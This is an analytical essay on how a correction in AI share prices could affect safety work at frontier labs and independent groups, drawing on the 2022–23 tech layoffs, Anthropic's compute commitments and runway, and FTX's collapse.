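Technology companies cut staff in late 2022 and 2023, after the Nasdaq index lost about a third of its value in a year. Some of those laid off worked on AI ethics or on trust and safety, which means keeping abuse, fraud and illegal material off a service. These layoffs are the nearest precedent for a frontier lab, because the work is similar and some of the companies are the same.

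| Company | Cut to all staff | Reported cut to safety or ethics staff |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, November 2022 | About 50% | About 15% of trust and safety; all but one of the AI ethics team |
| Meta, autumn 2022 | 13% | Closed its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people |
| Google, January 2023 | 6% | About a third of Jigsaw, a unit working on online threats such as misinformation |
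| Microsoft, early 2023 | Under 5% | All seven remaining members of its AI ethics and society team |

The figures for Twitter come partly from Yoel Roth, then its head of trust and safety, who said front-line moderators had lost the fewest jobs. Advertisers don't want to appear next to abuse, so Twitter had a commercial reason to keep those moderators. The AI ethics team's work on problems such as bias in Twitter's algorithms mattered to users and the public but brought in little money.

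Twitter did not spare its trust-and-safety staff when it cut jobs. Australia's online safety regulator reported in January 2024 that the company, by then called X, had cut these staff by 30% worldwide by May 2023, and the engineers who worked on trust and safety by 80%. Elon Musk, who had bought the company, told the BBC that its total staff had fallen from just under 8,000 to about 1,500, also a cut of about 80%. The comparison is rough because the 30% includes contractors and Musk's figures probably don't, but it suggests that the company cut the specialised engineers about as heavily as its staff overall.

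Microsoft's decision to lay off its ethics and society team looks much less severe when the company's other work on responsible AI is considered. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that the team had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to seven, and that Microsoft then laid off the seven. But Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, and said in May that 129 people worked full-time on responsible AI. Losing seven people from a group of that size would be a cut of about 5%, close to the share of jobs cut across the whole company. Most of the team's earlier members had moved to other jobs at Microsoft, where they may or may not have done similar work.

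News reports also give a biased picture, since journalists cover ethics teams that close but not those that keep their budgets. Nobody has published a full count of safety staff at these companies before and after the layoffs. The table shows that small, separate teams were vulnerable, but it does not show that companies cut safety staff more than other staff overall.

Lack of money can't explain most of these decisions, because Google, Meta and Microsoft were all still very profitable. But investors were demanding lower costs. In October 2022 the investment firm Altimeter published an open letter urging Meta to cut its staff costs by at least 20%, and in November the hedge fund TCI told Alphabet that it had too many employees. The founders of both companies had enough votes to ignore these demands, but both companies made large cuts. Falling advertising sales alone may have persuaded them.

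According to Schiffer and Newton, a Microsoft executive told the ethics team that the company's leaders were pressing to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. Microsoft was cutting costs while racing its competitors, so a fall in share prices had evidently not made it more patient.

Many safety staff at a frontier lab may be better protected from layoffs than these teams were, because they work on the model itself. Business customers won't buy a model that ignores instructions or leaks private data, so a lab that laid these people off would soon have a worse product. Staff who study whether a future model might deceive its developers, or who argue for delaying a release, are more like Twitter's AI ethics team. Their work mostly benefits people outside the company, and cutting it might not affect sales for years.

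## What would a fall in AI valuations do to safety work?

A *correction* is a large and lasting fall in the share prices of AI companies. Its effect on safety work depends partly on why prices fall. If a lab's shares drop because a lock-up ends and more shares can be traded, its customers pay as much as before and it keeps the money it has already raised. The drop matters only when the lab sells more shares, pays its staff in shares, or relies on outside researchers whose donors own its shares. If the shares drop because customers are leaving, the lab also loses income while its compute bills stay the same.

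Todd (2024) anticipated several of these effects in *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety*. Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated from option prices that Nvidia's shares had about a 15% chance of losing more than half their value within a year. In autumn 2026 the shares fell 47.5% in under seven weeks, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026).

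### How long could Anthropic last without new money?

Anthropic has published enough figures for a rough estimate, which rests on these assumptions:

- Anthropic raises nothing after its listing and starts October 2026 with $250 billion. This is an upper limit, because its co-founders received part of the listing money. Interest, tax and its credit line are left out.
- It pays $70.7 billion for compute in the first 12 months and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, the commitments that EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports. After the first year, that averages $117 billion a year. It buys no other compute and cancels nothing.
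- Its other costs stay at $4.6 billion a quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives revenue of $17.0 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 15%, so costs were $14.4 billion before share-based pay and charitable charges. Compute took 58% of revenue, or $9.8 billion, according to figures in AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026).

Revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter. If growth halved to 23.5% a quarter and stayed there, revenue would still more than double every year and cover all these payments. The table shows three harder cases.

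| Revenue after September 2026 | First 12 months | Each later year | Cash at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth halves again every quarter | $95 billion | About $105 billion | $156 billion |
| Revenue stays at its third-quarter level | $68 billion | $68 billion | $9 billion |
| Revenue drops at once to half that level | $34 billion | $34 billion | None: the money runs out around September 2029 |

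Anthropic could therefore survive a long closure of the stock market, but not a long loss of customers. Customers can leave quickly. Kahn reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. In June, customers had signed up for only about $10.8 billion of future services.

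The $9 billion left in the second case is too small to rely on. Share-based pay came to roughly $1.1 billion a quarter, and if staff insisted on cash instead, it would cost $19 billion by the end of 2030. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) also mentions $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments that the stated total excludes.

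However, Anthropic could reduce its bills. AdValorem reports that about $213.8 billion of the commitments can be terminated or depend on conditions such as a supplier finding finance. According to Cape Fear Advisors, either side can end the $1.25 billion-a-month SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice. Dario Amodei has said the company plans for growth near the bottom tenth of its forecasts. The flat case already looks pessimistic, since the research firm Sacra estimates that annualized revenue had reached $80 billion by the end of October.

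A correction would affect OpenAI much sooner. At its third-quarter rate of loss, it would use up $10 billion of cash in less than three months. Its backers might also have less to invest. Dina reports that shares in SoftBank, one of the largest backers, fell 14.5% on 20 November.

### Would a lab cut safety work first?

Anthropic doesn't publish what it spends on safety work. If it spent 5% of its annualized third-quarter costs, excluding share-based pay and charitable charges, that would be about $2.9 billion a year. At 1% it would be $0.6 billion, and at 10%, $5.8 billion.

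In the flat-revenue case, Anthropic would pay out about $68 billion a year more than it took in, starting in October 2027. At the 5% figure, ending all safety work would close only about 4% of that gap, too little to rescue a lab with such large fixed payments. Managers might still cut safety work, as some technology companies cut small ethics teams in 2022 and 2023.

Fixed payments could even help safety researchers get compute. If customers left, some of the chips Anthropic had to pay for would stand idle, and a safety team could use them at almost no extra cost. A team training a larger model could use them too, so whether the slump led to more safety research or faster training would depend on who got the chips.

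A correction also lowers the value of share-based pay. An engineer whose unvested shares were worth $1 million at $83 each would have $500,000 at $41.50. The lab could make up the difference with cash or more shares. Rivals could easily outbid it for staff if only its shares had fallen. If every AI company's shares had fallen, most rivals would also have less to offer, though Google could still pay from its advertising profits.

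The effect on safety staff is harder to predict. Some work at a lab for its mission and would accept lower pay. Others may disagree with its decisions but stay because of their unvested shares, and if the price fell, they would give up less money by resigning and speaking out. A high price can also lead staff to leave, by making them rich enough to do so. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), many of Anthropic's staff can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. They would lose the most from a fall before then.

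### Fewer rivals and slower training

A correction could force a weaker lab to close or merge. Fewer competitors should make a race less dangerous, as in Gan's model. But a failed lab leaves behind chips, staff and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A bankruptcy court tries to get creditors as much money as possible, so the weights could go to a less careful buyer.

Training would probably slow across the industry, though perhaps not for long. If a correction halved quarterly chip sales and growth then returned to doubling every nine months, sales would run nine months behind their earlier trend. Total compute would at first fall behind by less, because existing chips would keep working. Todd expected only a modest delay.

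AI companies that survive a crash might not slow down. If the price of renting chips fell by half, a lab with an unchanged budget could rent twice as many. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* quotes a forecast that founders will keep building after a crash and benefit from lower costs, and concludes that a crash alone won't deter AI companies.

Staff cuts may also slow research less than they used to. Anthropic warned in its filing of 2 November that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If AI models do more of the research, a lab's pace depends less on how many researchers it employs and more on its compute.

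### What FTX's collapse did to safety funding

Researchers outside the labs depend heavily on donors, and in November 2022 one of their largest donors disappeared within days. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had launched a charity called the FTX Future Fund that February to support work on AI safety, pandemics and other long-term risks. By September the fund had committed about $160 million.

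Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, counted among its assets billions of dollars' worth of FTT, a token FTX had created. Alameda could not have sold so much of it at the market price. Early in November, after a news report on Alameda's accounts, a large holder announced that it would sell its FTT. The price fell by more than three quarters within days, and customers rushed to withdraw money that FTX didn't have because Alameda had been using their deposits.

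The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that it probably wouldn't honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several projects on long-term risks, later agreed to return about $27 million it had already received. FTX also owned Anthropic shares that had cost it $500 million. Its administrators sold them in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, but that money went to creditors.

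FTX's collapse involved fraud, so an ordinary fall in valuations needn't be as sudden or as complete. But Open Philanthropy, another major donor, also lost money in 2022. Now called Coefficient Giving, it gets most of its funds from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and Meta's shares lost almost two thirds of their value that year. It invited applications from groups that had lost FTX grants, but paused most new commitments on long-term risks for a while and raised its standards for funding them.

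### How much do safety donors depend on AI shares?

Coefficient Giving has probably supplied more than half of all donations to AI safety. Another major donor, Jaan Tallinn, made his first fortune from Skype and was an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody has published a full account of safety donors' investments, but most of the money evidently comes from technology fortunes, and a growing share of it from AI.

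Anthropic's listing could add far more.

| Promise | Reported value | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge | $112 billion at $83 a share | 80% of the shares of all seven |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion at about $95 a share | About 847 million non-voting shares |
| Staff pledges | $23 billion | |
| Company's matching donations | $53 billion | Up to three times what an employee gives |

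Pollard reports the first figure. The other three are TechCrunch estimates. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) repeats them and adds that charities had not yet received any of the money. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) notes that the co-founders' pledge is voluntary and can be revoked.

These sums rise and fall with Anthropic's valuation. In January 2026 Forbes put each co-founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion, according to Fortune (2026). At that level, the pledge would have been worth about $21 billion. By November the pledge was worth more than five times as much, and it would lose $56 billion in value if the share price halved.

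Only some of this money will go to AI safety, since charities in fields from global health to animal welfare also hope for a share. But 1% of the co-founders' pledge would be $1.1 billion, or $560 million if the price halved. Either amount is probably more than all donors together gave to AI safety in any year before 2026. A correction is therefore more likely to shrink a planned expansion than to wipe out existing funding. Organisations that hire now in the hope of future gifts are most at risk.

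Outside funding would also fall just when the labs were short of money, so independent groups couldn't easily hire researchers the labs laid off. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute are less exposed, because taxpayers fund them.

### Would governments regulate more or less?

Todd expected a crash to make regulation harder for some years. People who had warned about powerful AI would look as though they had fallen for a bubble, and the issue would seem less urgent. Some campaigners argue instead that the period after a crash would be the best time to pass binding rules, because AI companies would have less money and prestige with which to influence politicians.

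Past crashes have led to new laws. The US Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002, after the dot-com crash and accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, and the Dodd–Frank Act in 2010, after the financial crisis. Both laws mainly addressed harm that investors, borrowers and taxpayers had just suffered. An AI crash would give politicians similar reasons to regulate the industry's accounts and borrowing, but it wouldn't be evidence that the models themselves were dangerous.

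A government might also bail out a lab. In a comment on *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, Karthik Tadepalli thinks people underestimate this possibility. The government could demand stronger safety measures in return for its money, or it could push the lab to move faster for fear of falling behind China.

Politics can move share prices too. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell 4.4% in early November 2026 after midterm voters backed limits on data centres. If tighter rules follow a fall like this, investors may simply have sold because they expected the rules.

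### More time or less safety work?

These effects support two opposing views. One is that a correction slows the race and gives safety researchers time to catch up. The other is that labs and donors cut safety work first, while the surviving labs buy cheap compute and continue the race.

Both can be partly true, so the net effect depends on the total safety work done before dangerous capabilities arrive. Suppose such a capability is *T* years away and a correction delays it by *D* years. If safety work otherwise continues at a steady rate, the correction increases the total as long as it cuts that rate by less than *D*/(*T* + *D*). With a nine-month delay, the break-even cut is 27% if the capability is two years away, 16% if four and 9% if eight.

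This assumes the cut lasts until the capability arrives. A lab that halved its safety work for one year and then restored it would lose six months of work, which a nine-month delay would more than replace. But researchers who leave the field may not return, and some safety research needs the newest models, so extra time spent waiting for those models is worth less.

The more hopeful view fits Anthropic and Google best, because both could pay for safety work through several bad years. The pessimistic view is more convincing for OpenAI and for independent groups, which might have to make large cuts within months. If cheap chips let the surviving labs keep developing AI at full speed, no slowdown would make up for those cuts.

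### Did labs change their plans in November 2026?

Between 6 October and 20 November 2026, the Nasdaq lost 17.9% and the S&P 500 lost 11.6%, according to Bomey. The Nasdaq fell about 10% in the last of those weeks, its worst weekly loss since March 2020, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达暴跌14%，Anthropic IPO次日险破发，AI交易雪崩，纳指跌超5%！发生了什么？* (2026), a Chinese news article. The article attributed the sell-off to doubts about the returns on AI spending, trouble at Nvidia, expectations of higher interest rates and investors abandoning a widely held bet.

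According to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, investors had talked of valuing Anthropic at $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion in late October. The company still went ahead at a fully diluted valuation of about $1.5 trillion and sold more shares than it had planned. Its reported commitments also rose from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion between its filings of 2 and 10 November, although it had probably spent months negotiating the contracts behind the increase.

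OpenAI's decision to postpone its listing until 2027 looks more like a change of plan. But on 28 October, before the worst of the fall, Parekh (2026) already expected a 2027 listing in the newsletter article *AI*. OpenAI also kept seeking money from private investors in November.

Outsiders would struggle to detect an unannounced change in either company's safety budget or training schedule. The fall may also have been too short to cause one, since a lab with several years of cash had no reason to cut its research over a few bad weeks. Deutscher (2026), in *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*, reported that Anthropic's shares had begun to recover by 25 November, and a week later they were well above the offer price.

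### What could protect safety work?

A lab could set money aside for safety work while its shares are expensive. If safety work costs Anthropic $2.9 billion a year, three years would cost $8.7 billion, or about 3.5% of $250 billion. A promise from managers might not be enough, since OpenAI's superalignment team never got all the compute the company had promised. Managers or creditors would find it harder to take money from a separate trust. But trustees couldn't give researchers access to the newest models, or make the lab act on the researchers' findings.

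Donors could sell some of their AI shares before any fall in price. Suppose a foundation owns $1 billion of AI shares and gives away $100 million a year. If it moves $300 million into safe bonds, it can pay for three years of grants whatever happens to the shares. If their price then halves, the foundation loses 35% of its money instead of 50%. If the price doubles instead, it misses out on $300 million.

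Todd is reluctant to recommend selling everything. If AI transforms the economy, AI shares could greatly outperform the rest of the market, so safety donors who had sold would be relatively poor when their money was most needed. Greg Colbourn, replying to the essay, objects that donors who own AI shares have a conflict of interest, because a pause in AI development would cost them money. Todd shares this concern. Another commenter, Ebenezer Dukakis, suggests investments that rise when AI shares fall, which would give donors more to spend if a crash gave safety work extra time.

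Longer vesting gives managers more reason to think about the long run, but it doesn't protect a safety budget. After a large fall it might even encourage risk, because a manager whose shares are nearly worthless has little to lose from a hasty release and a lot to gain if it revives the share price. Labs could also pay safety staff more in cash and less in shares, so that a fall in the share price would reduce their pay less.

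Rules that bind all labs would protect some safety work more directly. If the law required certain tests before a release, a lab short of money couldn't save by skipping them, and its rivals couldn't gain an advantage that way either. But the law would protect only the work it named, so long-term research would remain optional. Labs in other countries might not have to comply, and politicians might relax the rules in a slump to help the industry. Fines would also do little to deter a lab about to go bankrupt.

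None of these measures settles what happens to a failed lab's models. Under the Dodd–Frank Act, the largest American banks must plan for their own orderly failure. A similar plan for an AI lab could specify who would guard the model weights and keep monitoring for misuse while a court sold the company. The lab would have to set aside money for this before it failed, because its creditors would then have a claim on everything else.
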